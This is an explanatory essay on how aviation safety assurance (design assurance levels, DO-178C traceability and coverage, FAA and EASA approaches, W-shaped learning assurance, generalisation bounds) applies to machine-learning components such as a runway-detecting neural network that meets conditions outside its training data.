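# What aviation safety practice can offer learning systems that meet conditions outside their training data

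## How aviation assures safety, and what learning from data changes

Aviation safety practice consists of the rules, engineering methods and working habits that manufacturers, airlines and regulators use to keep the risk of flying low. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) credits the industry's safety record to clear assignment of responsibility, a disciplined engineering process, thorough testing and analysis, and the management of risks while aircraft are in service. At the time, manufacturers wanted to put machine learning systems on aircraft, but the industry had no agreed method for showing that such systems are safe.

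In ordinary programming, a programmer writes down what the software should do in each case. In machine learning, the developer instead collects examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match them. The model is often a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Such a network can do things that nobody knows how to program directly, such as picking out a runway in a camera image, but it can also go wrong on inputs unlike its examples. Aviation's methods were developed for machines whose behaviour people had specified in advance, and it is still disputed how many of those methods work for a system that learned its behaviour.

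### Safety culture, narrow and wide

In the narrow sense, safety culture is the priority an organisation gives to safety, as shown in its values, assumptions and habits. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter in a US study of emerging hazards in commercial aviation, starts from Edgar Schein's theory of organisations. Schein distinguished between the visible signs of a culture (such as whom it rewards), the values it professes, and shared assumptions so familiar that members rarely put them into words. James Reason's 1997 work has influenced the FAA more than Schein's. For Reason, a safe organisation is an informed one. Its people report problems, including their own mistakes, and its managers do not punish honest errors (a "just culture"). It also learns from the reports and changes procedures that lead to mistakes.

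Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whom the National Academies also cite, added that culture lies in practices as much as in mindsets. Safety culture in the wide sense therefore includes assurance, the planned activities and evidence that justify confidence that a system's risk is acceptable. The wide sense is the useful one for learning systems, because a developer could copy an airline's attitudes and still have nothing equivalent to a manufacturer's test records.

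Eight elements of this wider culture might transfer to learning systems. Before a design enters service, regulators demand stricter work where a failure would do more harm (graded rigour). Engineers write requirements and trace each one to the part of the design that fulfils it. They test the result and keep the approved version under configuration control, so that everyone knows exactly which version is flying. Once the aircraft is in service, a trained crew operates it, the manufacturer monitors the fleet, staff report incidents, and independent investigators examine accidents.

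### From the severity of a failure to a line of code

Section 25.1309 of the US standards for large aeroplanes governs the safety of on-board systems, and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular of August 2024, sets out how a manufacturer can comply with it. Engineers consider what would happen if each of the aeroplane's functions stopped or malfunctioned, and sort the resulting failure conditions by severity. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. It is hazardous if it could seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the flight crew, or would give the pilots so much work that they could not be relied on to do their tasks properly. Major conditions cut safety margins significantly and may cause injuries. Minor ones mean slightly more work in the cockpit or some discomfort in the cabin.

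Each class has a limit on how often the condition may occur and a design assurance level (DAL), a letter indicating how rigorous development must be. The last column below shows how many objectives software must meet at each level under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. The counts come from Rapita Systems, which makes verification tools.

| Failure condition | Ceiling, average probability per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives |
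|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | about 1 in 10,000,000 | B | 69 |
| Major | about 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | about 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 |

The probabilities are fleet averages. Engineers divide the number of times they expect a condition to occur, over the operating lives of all aeroplanes of the type, by the total hours those aeroplanes fly. A thousand aeroplanes each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years would log 90 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, the expected count of a given catastrophic condition would be 0.09, which fits the rule's notion of an event that nobody anticipates in the life of the type. At the hazardous ceiling, the expected count would be about nine.

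The FAA first set numerical targets for system failures in 1982. Under its circular, these targets supplement engineering judgement, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The requirement that no single failure may lead to catastrophe has no numerical target. With narrow exceptions, it applies however improbable engineers believe the failure to be. The FAA also considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error, so an analysis may assume that a pilot completes the corrective action if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

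Failure rates suit parts that wear out, such as pumps and wires, but software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first flight and causes harm when certain inputs occur. The circular defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, and an error as a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation, which may cause a failure but is not itself one. Engineers can find errors in simple equipment by testing everything, but they cannot do this with complex software, either because they cannot determine all the states the system might enter or because there would be too many tests to run.

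They also cannot run the software and count its failures, because observing a rate of one failure per billion hours would take at least a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on a single machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot feasibly establish the confidence that safety-critical software needs. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from an aerospace research consortium that included manufacturers, the FAA and NASA, cites their argument.

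Aviation relies instead on development assurance: systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected their errors. According to the AVSI report, safety assessments give software no reliability figure. They rest on the assumption that a program developed with the rigour required for its level will not contribute a design error to a hazard. This assumption has worked for conventional software, and AVSI's project members thought the results arguably justified the purely qualitative treatment. It still depends on the quality of the development process.

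DO-178C is at the centre of that process. The standard and its previous edition had been the main route to approval for airliner software for about two decades when *Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015) examined the reasoning behind them. The standard's method is a chain of requirements. Suppose that an aeroplane must warn its crew when it comes in to land with the wheels up. Engineers refine this into a requirement on the warning system, then into detailed requirements on the software (sound the alarm if height is below a stated value and the gear is not locked down), and then into code. They write tests from the requirements. They can trace every requirement to code and a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement that explains why it is there.

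Engineers check that second direction by measuring structural coverage, which means running the tests and recording which parts of the code they execute. In the Electronic Design interview *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski insists that the tests must come from the detailed requirements, since those describe the intended behaviour. Code that these tests don't reach suggests a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

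The most critical software must pass a demanding form of this check, called modified condition/decision coverage. According to Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, the tests must use every entry and exit point, produce every outcome of each decision, and make each condition within a decision both true and false. They must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. In an example from LDRA's *DO-178C structural coverage analysis*, a decision with six conditions has 64 possible combinations, but seven well-chosen tests are enough. Together, tracing and coverage support the claim that the software does what its requirements state and nothing else.

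### What breaks when behaviour comes from data

A hypothetical example illustrates each link in the chain. A manufacturer builds a runway detector, a neural network that locates the runway in images from a camera in the aircraft's nose. The developers train it on many thousands of clear daytime approaches to a set of airports. In service, it encounters snow on the ground, low sun glaring into the lens, and an airport that was not in its training data.

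The first steps of the chain still work when a component learns from data. Engineers can still ask what would happen if the detector marked the wrong strip of ground, and use the answer to assign a severity and a DAL. A wrong mark might be minor if pilots use the detector as one more cue in good visibility, but it could be catastrophic if the detector alone guides an automatic landing.

Engineers cannot refine "find the runway" into detailed software requirements, because nobody can write down what a runway is in terms of pixels. Goodloe, a researcher at NASA, uses the term "actionable specification" for a requirement that engineers can refine into a precise statement of what the system must do. In logical form, a program S is correct if, whenever a starting condition ψ holds and S runs, S finishes in a state where the requirement φ holds. φ is easy to write for the landing-gear warning,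 but developers of a program that recognises runways, or hummingbirds in Goodloe's own example, have gigabytes of pictures instead of a φ.

AVSI concluded that, with the technology and practice of 2020, the training pictures could not themselves serve as the specification. A training set may be incomplete, and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the system could meet. An engineer can infer a level of safety from a written specification, but pictures of sunny approaches to familiar airports give no basis for inferring how safely the system would handle snow.

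Training then produces the lowest level of the design directly, and traceability ends there. The FAA describes a large network as thousands of weights performing basic arithmetic that no engineer can trace to a higher requirement. The conventional methods still apply to the hardware and software that run the network. They can establish that the on-board computer carries out the trained model's arithmetic exactly, but not whether the model itself is correct.

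Structural coverage has the opposite problem of being trivially easy to achieve. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. Their companies have an interest in getting such systems approved. A conventional program handles different situations on different branches, so an unexecuted branch is a sign that some situation may not have been tested. A network puts images of snowy and sunny runways through the same multiplications, with different numbers. One photograph of a sunny runway can therefore run all the code without showing whether the network can handle snow. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of executed code, but Goodloe finds that kind of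 coverage easy to achieve and "not very meaningful either".

Learned models also complicate failure analysis. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail, such as a valve sticking open or shut, and work out the consequences. The FAA warns that a learned model's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable at all. The detector's developers can list "finds no runway" and "marks the wrong place" as failures, but they cannot list all the scenes that would cause them. A frozen river, a motorway, or a taxiway cleared of snow beside a runway that is still white might cause either failure. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the model, with further tests of the system and the aircraft. Such tests will find some of the scenes that trigger failures, but they don't show how many remain.

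Redundancy also offers less protection when the software is learned. Aircraft often run the same software on several independent computers, because a hardware fault will seldom strike them all at once. This assumes that the software is correct, and AVSI notes that the assumption may not hold for learned models. If a detector misreads the frozen river, three copies of it will all make the same mistake.

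Mathematical proof offers a partial way around this problem. Researchers can state a few properties of a network exactly, the best known being local robustness. A network N is robust at an image x₀, within a distance δ, if every image x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ receives the same label, so that N(x) = N(x₀). Reluplex, one of the tools that can prove such statements, verified safety properties of a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons. The AVSI report compared this with a simple network for reading handwritten digits, which may have 630,016 comparable units. It also described later tools that ran hundreds of times faster but had not yet been shown to work on real systems. Even with faster tools, a robustness proof covers only small changes to an image the engineers already have, so it would not cover snow, which changes most of the image.

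These problems are more serious for some applications than for others. Engineers have long known how to build collision-avoidance systems by conventional means, so they can specify what counts as a right answer and check a network against it. Goodloe would start with such applications, and with cases where a network replaces an existing program to save computing power, such as fuel management. Perception has no conventional solution, which is why engineers want machine learning for it. The runway detector is therefore a hard case, and demand is strongest for systems of this kind.

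### Learned and learning systems

The discussion so far assumes that the developers train the detector and freeze its weights before installing it. The FAA calls such a system "learned AI" and uses "learning AI" for a model that keeps changing from data while in use. With a learned system, assessors have a fixed model to examine. The manufacturer may record images in service, retrain the model on them and issue an update, but each new version goes through safety assurance before it flies.

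If the detector adjusted its weights after every landing, within a week every aeroplane in the fleet would carry different software, none of it the version the regulator approved. The FAA reasons that, because nobody can qualify each version, assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, which it regards as a research topic. AVSI warns that configuration control would be lost, the system might learn the wrong lesson, and pilots could no longer train for consistent behaviour. Its report advised manufacturers to collect data in flight but do the learning on the ground, and to have each new version certified before release.

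A frozen model avoids those difficulties, but it can still meet conditions that differ from its training data. The FAA expects the developer to consider the whole range of conditions the product will meet in its lifetime, and to handle later departures from that range through the same in-service safety programme that covers conventional equipment.

### Uncertainty and distribution shift

Some of the detector's uncertainty comes from gaps in its training data. Its developers collected no snowy images, so its output on a snowy approach is a guess, which a winter of filming would improve. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself. If glare has turned half the image white, the image no longer shows the runway's edge, and training on more glare-filled images would not recover it. A second sensor might remove this uncertainty, so the boundary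 between the two kinds depends on the equipment as well as on the world.

Developers usually measure performance by holding back some of their images and testing the finished model on them. The score is a fair estimate of performance on new images from the training distribution, meaning the same range of situations in the same proportions. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the situations met in use. If x is an image and y is the correct answer about it, the training data have a joint distribution p(x, y), which equals both p(x)·p(y|x) and p(y)·p(x|y). Each kind of shift changes a different factor.

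In an input shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the rule that connects an image to its correct answer, p(y|x), stays the same. Snow and glare are input shifts, and so, mostly, is the unfamiliar airport. The network never learned the part of the rule that covers the new images. Training on images from the new conditions can fill that gap, to the extent that they contain the information needed.

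A shift in the frequency of outcomes changes p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose the detector reports a runway in 99% of the images that contain one and in 1% of those that do not. If half the test images contain a runway, 99% of its reports are correct. If the detector runs for a whole flight, in which perhaps one image in a hundred contains a runway, only half of its reports are correct. The network is the same and runways look as they did in training, but a pilot who had learned to trust the reports would now be wrong to do so.

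The relation between image and label, p(y|x), can also change. If an airport converts an old runway into a taxiway, the correct label for the same view changes from "runway" to "not runway". At the unfamiliar airport, a broad taxiway may look just like the runways in the training set. Adding more images from the original airports does not help and may reinforce the wrong answer. A monitor that compares incoming images with the training data would also miss the problem, because the images resemble that data.

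## The view that existing aviation rules are enough for a model frozen before use

The FAA expects its existing safety regulations to cover learned models if developers freeze the weights before use. These regulations require an aircraft designer to show that each system performs its intended function and that the design keeps the effects of any failure acceptable. They are performance-based, meaning they specify the result and let the designer choose how to achieve it. The FAA notes in its roadmap that it relied on the same regulations when software first entered aircraft designs. A neural network that locates runways has an intended function and can fail, so on this view the regulations apply to it as they would to a radio altimeter.

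The claim concerns only the regulations, not the methods by which manufacturers show compliance. In the same document, the FAA calls its existing guidance on software and complex hardware "not adequate" for learned models, mainly because traceability breaks. The runway detector's manufacturer could assign it a DAL but would have no accepted method of showing that the network meets it. The agency's *Technical Discipline* page states that assuring machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The preceding sentence describes systems that keep improving in operation, so the remark may not be about frozen models. Even if it is, it is compatible with keeping the regulations and looking for new evidence to satisfy them.

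The FAA's working principle is to keep every existing requirement, process and method unless it proves inadequate. This includes how aviation assigns responsibility. Trung Pham, the FAA's chief scientific and technical adviser on machine learning, divides responsibility for a learned model among four groups in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025). The makers of the training software are responsible for the learning process, and the model's developers are responsible for what it does. The engineers who turn it into on-board software are responsible for that software, and the company applying for approval is responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft.

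### Starting where mistakes cost little

The FAA has no general method for frozen models, so it is learning from individual projects. It agrees on criteria with each applicant in an issue paper, which records a certification question and how the two sides resolved it. The FAA intends to turn the answers into general policy once several projects have raised similar questions.

The first projects are meant to involve functions whose failure would have minor effects. The FAA also takes into account that society accepts more risk from experimental aircraft and small drones than from scheduled airliners. It suggests that DAL D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system that could cause loss of control. A manufacturer could therefore fly its runway detector on drones years before proposing it for an airliner. In 2024, the FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned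 systems might be possible in three to five years.

### Six characteristics of a trained model

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants to evaluate the model that will fly, and it is concerned that a draft industry standard focuses on the development process, as European guidance also does. In meetings with manufacturers, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics and to supply evidence that the deployed system complies. Some of the characteristics depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work.

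| Characteristic | Meaning | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Distance between the runway edges it marks and those that people marked on the same images |
| Behaviour | Output inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Its marks on clear daytime approaches, and whatever it does with a snowy one |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Likely distance from the true edges on images from new flights |
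| Level of confidence | Quantitative assessment of how good the model's output is | How sure engineers can be that its marks are within the permitted distance |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes | How far the marked edge moves when the image darkens slightly |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values by the modelling data | Whether the images include every runway width, sun angle and visibility in the ODD |

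Engineers can measure precision and sensitivity on images they already have. They need new images to measure expected error and confidence, and showing a lower error rate takes more of them. Suppose the detector completes n independent test approaches without marking a wrong strip of ground. If its true error rate per approach is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 approaches without an error, engineers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. Showing a rate below one in a billion at the same confidence would take about three billion error-free approaches. Both results apply only to flights with the same mix of conditions as the tests.

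Behaviour and completeness require the manufacturer to decide whether the ODD includes snow. If it does, the modelling data must include snow too; otherwise, anything the detector does on a snowy approach counts as unintended behaviour. This is more informative than a single test score, but it doesn't help with a condition that nobody thought of when writing the ODD. In *I'm Here to Learn*, an interview with Rick Adams, Pham acknowledged that the data have to be complete, "but nobody knows how to assure that completeness requirement".

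Pham also told Adams that the FAA treats a learned model like any other engineering component, which must meet a minimum standard of performance. His example was a network that recognises airports so that pilots don't land at the wrong one. He doubted that the FAA could require it to recognise both of Houston's airports equally well if it recognised each well enough for safety. But the minimum would have to hold at each airport separately, since a good average can hide a poor result at one.

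### The cruise-level adviser

The FAA has already approved a means of compliance for one neural network. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, using a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company chose the function as a low-risk trial. The function is graded DAL D because it only gives advice, which the pilot can reject.

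Collins began with a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and ODD. The paper also covered where the training data came from, how Collins selected them, and which tools and settings it used in training. It gave test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the criteria for the advisory function. The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The requirements were not relaxed for the network even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

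The case shows that existing regulations can accommodate a neural network, but it is weak evidence that they can do so for critical functions. The network replaces a known algorithm, so engineers can compute the right answer for as many test inputs as they like, which they cannot do for runway images. At DAL D, the network also avoids some of the hardest problems, because DO-178C requires structural coverage only at level C and above. If the network suggests a poor altitude, the likely result is wasted fuel or a pilot who ignores the advice. A detector guiding an automatic landing would have none of these advantages.

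### The Overarching Properties

For functions that conventional standards cannot handle, the FAA and NASA are exploring a different kind of argument. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from a certification workgroup at the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, traces it to a 2016 FAA initiative called the Overarching Properties. The aim was to find a minimum set of properties such that the FAA could certify any product shown to have them all. There are three:

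- **Intent**: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness**: the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity**: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The runway detector lacks intent if airlines want it to work in winter but its requirements omit snow. It lacks correctness if the requirements include snow but the network misreads snowy images. Innocuity concerns whatever else the network may have learned, such as a tendency to mark any long pale strip between dark fields as a runway. Engineers cannot identify the part of a network that produces such a tendency, and the FAA regards innocuity as the largest challenge for AI.

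According to the white paper, these properties are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance until someone refines them for a particular type of system. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) warns more specifically that if neither the safety assessment nor the component's specification leads to a requirement for robustness or explainability, the applicant need not demonstrate either, and the model could remain a black box.

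### An argument for a system that could cause a catastrophe

Paul, Prince and colleagues, who work for GE companies, refined the properties for a demanding case in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026). The FAA sponsored the report, but it is not FAA policy.

Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate subsystem, in which an input filter blocks images unlike the training data and a neural network processes the rest. The network outputs d, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, and θ, the angle between the aircraft and that line. A flight management computer uses the three pairs of numbers to calculate a correction, then sends commands to the autopilot. The researchers assumed DAL A because a steering failure could be catastrophic.

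The network was a public model trained on simulated images of a single runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. A version trained only on morning images had a combined squared error of 2.3 on new morning images and 103.4 on night images. Training on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images together reduced the night error to 15.7. That was still more than four times the error in any of the daytime conditions, although a quarter of the training images showed the runway at night. The average error across the four conditions was about 6.4, higher than any of the daytime errors but less than half the night error. A system could therefore meet a requirement on average error and still perform poorly at night.

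The researchers then set out what an applicant would have to show for each property. For intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, and the training data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions. For correctness, engineers must use data not used in development to verify the trained model and then its implementation on the target computer or a suitable stand-in.

Since nobody can isolate the unneeded parts of a network, the innocuity argument is about effects. It counts as a failure condition any behaviour of the filter or network that could contribute to a breach of the system's safety assessment. A wrong answer on a new image therefore counts even if the network is as accurate as anyone could expect. The argument rests on two premises:

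1. The safety assessment identifies every failure condition.
2. For every failure condition identified, a requirement on the component or on equipment downstream mitigates it.

If both premises are true, any harmful behaviour is a failure condition, so the assessment has identified it and a requirement mitigates it. The reasoning is valid, but the premises are hard to establish. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that proving an assessment has found every failure condition is difficult for systems in real-world environments.

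The first premise is more plausible if engineers list bad outputs rather than the scenes that cause them. The network produces only two numbers, which can be missing or wrong. The researchers do this at the subsystem level, where they list two failure conditions, the loss of correction data and hazardously misleading data. An engineer can foresee a wrong value of d without foreseeing a frozen river. The argument then depends mostly on the second premise, because the system needs protection against a wrong value whatever its cause.

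Suppose that snow covers the runway markings. The report requires training data to include all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output under foreseeable conditions. If the developers foresaw snow, they would have to train for it. If they did not, the input filter might block the images as unfamiliar, and the network would then produce no output. This may not be safe, since the report classes the loss of data from all three subsystems as catastrophic.

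If the filter lets the images through, the network may produce a wrong value that looks normal. A subsystem has no independent information to check the value against, so the researchers rely on the flight management computer, which must report a failure when the data from all three subsystems disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This would help if the subsystems made different errors, but snow is in view of all three cameras at once. Networks trained on similar images could produce the same wrong value, and the computer would then report no failure. Paul and colleagues call redundancy a simple illustration and say that there are other ways to catch such errors. Their list of unsolved problems includes how to define an abnormal input for the filter, how to test whether data represent complex conditions and how to detect a model's failures at run time. Until these problems are solved, the argument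 does not cover unfamiliar inputs.

### Judging a product whose behaviour nobody can list

Regulators have a good reason to examine the finished model: developers can follow a careful process and still produce a network with a serious flaw, and two training runs on the same data can produce different networks. However, if regulators give process less weight for learned models, they need more evidence about the product. A few thousand test approaches may be enough for a function whose failure would have minor effects, but testing alone cannot supply enough evidence for one whose failure would be catastrophic.

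At an FAA meeting in March 2024, Natasha Neogi of NASA asked in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* what counts as sufficient evidence that an AI component meets its requirements. She warned that without appropriate assurance, the industry faces "unknown and unmanageable risks".

In reply, the FAA proposes to limit the harm unlisted behaviour can do. Its roadmap calls for research into the kinds of aberrant behaviour learned models show, so that designers can allow for them elsewhere in the system. It also envisages testing some models without examining their internals, but only where that is adequate, and it would leave the most critical functions until last.

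Low-risk service could supply some of the missing evidence. If a fleet ran the runway detector in an advisory role on 10,000 approaches a day, a year without a serious error would put its error rate below about one in a million, with 95% confidence. This assumes that someone checks every output, that the approaches are independent and that the network doesn't change during the year. A test programme is unlikely to provide nearly as much evidence, but this limit is still about a thousand times higher than one in a billion. The year of service would also provide little evidence about airports and weather that the fleet did not encounter.

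General guidance has been slow to follow from individual projects. The FAA planned a draft policy statement and memo on AI for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but its timetable gave no date for advisory circulars. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, although it does not cover final documents or drafts whose comment period has ended. The industry standard that the FAA has been helping to develop also leaves out the hardest cases. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE, which are responsible for the standard, limited its first issue to non-adaptive models trained on labelled examples, at DAL C or below.

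The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) covers automation in general, including machine learning. It repeats the principle of working within existing regulations, with small changes where necessary. It also sorts automated tasks by the pilot's role. Assistive automation helps the pilot perform a task, while supervised automation requires the pilot to monitor it. Alternative automation works without supervision, but the pilot may have to do the task in some conditions. If a task is autonomous, the pilot has no means of performing it.

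In the framework, the FAA accepts that aircraft occasionally meet conditions their designers and operators did not plan for, and it expects the pilot to manage them. A pilot cannot do this for an autonomous task, so the automation must "reliably identify and execute appropriate behaviors for all possible operational conditions". The runway detector could qualify as an assistive system with fairly modest evidence, but to qualify as an autonomous one it would need evidence covering conditions that nobody has listed. The FAA has not yet shown how a manufacturer could provide that evidence.

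## The view that assurance must be rebuilt around data and training

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) agrees with the FAA that conventional development assurance is not enough for learned models. But EASA set out to write general guidance before approving its first applications, whereas the FAA starts from individual projects.

EASA reasons that training examples largely determine how a learned model behaves, much as requirements do for conventional software. A manufacturer should therefore examine its runway images, labels and training as strictly as it would examine the requirements for an ordinary program. In a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA wrote that assurance should "intuitively" shift to the data and the learning. It thought the main difficulty would be to guarantee that a model trained on samples performs adequately on operational data outside those samples.

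EASA calls the result learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition as planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and it must be sufficiently general and robust. Most of this definition repeats that of development assurance, with "learning" in place of "development". The requirement to generalise is new, because a model's score on its test images matters only if it predicts performance on other images.

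A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, has been turning the same idea into an industry standard. It began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to establish why engineers could not rely on existing standards. In *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) then compared existing standards and guidelines with the committee's draft list of learning assurance objectives and found that only three covered more than half of the list. This supports the case for a new standard, although the comparison used the committee's own draft and Kaakai is one of the committee's chairs.

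### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs up through tests to the requirements. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine learning avionics, added a second V for the learning, making a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The runway detector serves as an example of them here, with details chosen for illustration.

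The process starts with requirements, as usual. The team states how close the marked edges must be to the true ones, how often the detector may be wrong, and in what light, weather and kinds of airport it must work. It also writes requirements for the data, such as how many images must come from each condition and how accurate the labels must be. Reviewers look for requirements that are wrong or missing. If airlines plan to fly the detector in winter and the requirements omit snow, the omission is easiest to fix at this stage.

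The team then collects and labels images and divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the network during development, and a test set for the finished model. Checks at this stage are meant to find gaps in coverage and false labels, such as a taxiway marked as a runway. They should also cover overlap between the sets. If the team shuffles the frames of its videos before dividing them, almost identical pictures of the same approach will end up in both the training and test sets. The network could then score well on the test by remembering approaches from the training set.

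Before training, the team chooses its measures of performance, the network designs it will try and the rule for choosing among them, and sets up the computers and software. Choosing the measures in advance prevents people from picking whichever makes the result look best, and lets reviewers reject a bad one. For example, pixel accuracy is a bad measure for detecting a distant runway, because the runway is so small that a network could miss it completely and still classify over 99% of the image's pixels correctly.

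Developers train the network by repeatedly adjusting it on the training images and checking it on the validation images. The typical problem is overfitting, in which the network learns peculiarities of the training images. Developers can recognise it when the error on the training images keeps falling while the error on the validation images rises.

Once the team has chosen a model, it verifies the learned model by running it on the test images, which should reveal failures that the validation images didn't. The team examines where the model went wrong as well as how often, and passes the failure cases to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. If most of the errors occur when the sun is low, the assessment has to allow for that.

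Engineers then have to move the model from the training computers to a flight computer, which usually has less memory and processing power. To make it fit, they may store each weight with fewer digits or remove connections that seem to contribute little. Each change could alter the model's output, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects applicants to document every transformation and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour.

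Engineers therefore verify the model again after conversion. They repeat the accuracy tests, since rounding might have moved the marked edges, and they measure running time and memory use. An extra fifth of a second per image would be a problem even if the detector's marks were perfect, because an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 14 metres in that time and the marks would lag behind the view.

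Two checks remain. First, reviewers independently verify the data and learning, confirming that the team used the data as planned and that the data meet the requirements set for them. They might find that someone added test images to the training set to improve a poor score. Second, the engineers integrate the detector with its camera and the aircraft's other equipment, and test the whole system against the original requirements. This can expose mismatches between parts, such as a production camera with a wider lens than the one that took the training pictures.

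The committee's draft standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), applies these steps to the machine learning constituent, which it defines as one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. For the detector, this includes the code that crops and brightens each image before the network receives it. Changing that code could give the network images unlike any in its training set, even if its weights stayed the same. The usual standards for aircraft systems apply above the constituent, and those for software and hardware apply below it.

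EASA also wants explanations of how a model produces its results. For example, developers can make a heatmap showing which parts of an image most influenced the output. If the heatmaps showed that the detector relied mainly on the white numbers painted at the end of the runway, engineers could predict trouble in snow without having any images of snow. Few other methods can reveal an unwanted reliance like this before it causes an error. Where engineers cannot fully understand a model's internal logic, EASA expects further safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

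Daedalean's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) describes a trial of the W-shaped process on a real system of this kind, which used a camera to help pilots of small aircraft land, as a backup to GPS and other aids. The FAA took part, partly to learn whether the process could inform its own policy. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the system recognised runways in flight tests whether or not they had appeared in its training data. This is encouraging evidence about new airports, but it comes from a company that wants to sell such systems, and it doesn't show how the system would perform in weather absent from both the training data and the test flights.

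### What a test score can guarantee

EASA's learning assurance objective LM-04 calls for quantified generalisation bounds. Such a bound limits how much worse a model may do on new data than on its test data, provided both come from the same distribution.

The simplest bound uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Suppose the team tests the detector on n images and finds that it gets a fraction ê of them wrong. Let e be the true error, meaning the probability that it gets a new image from the same distribution wrong. If the test images are independent draws from that distribution, then for any margin ε,

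P(e − ê ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The left side is the probability that the test was so lucky that it understated the true error by ε or more. To be 99% confident that this has not happened, the team sets the right side to δ = 0.01 and solves for the margin:

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) = √(4.605 / 20,000) ≈ 0.015 for n = 10,000.

The true error may therefore exceed the measured error by about 1.5 percentage points. If the detector gets 1% of the test images wrong, the team can be 99% confident that its true error is below about 2.5%. The bound makes no assumption about how the network works, so it applies even to a model that nobody can interpret. Halving the 1.5-point margin takes four times as many test images.

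The guarantee depends on how the team collected and used those images. If the 10,000 images are 100 frames from each of 100 approaches, and the model gets either all the frames from an approach right or all of them wrong, the team has only 100 independent results and the margin grows to 15 points. The inequality also assumes that the team chose the model without looking at the test images. If the team tries 100 models on them and keeps the best, the margin has to hold for all 100 at once and becomes √(ln(100/0.01) / 20,000), or about 2.1 points. Cima and colleagues therefore warn that developers must carefully control any evaluation of several models on the test set.

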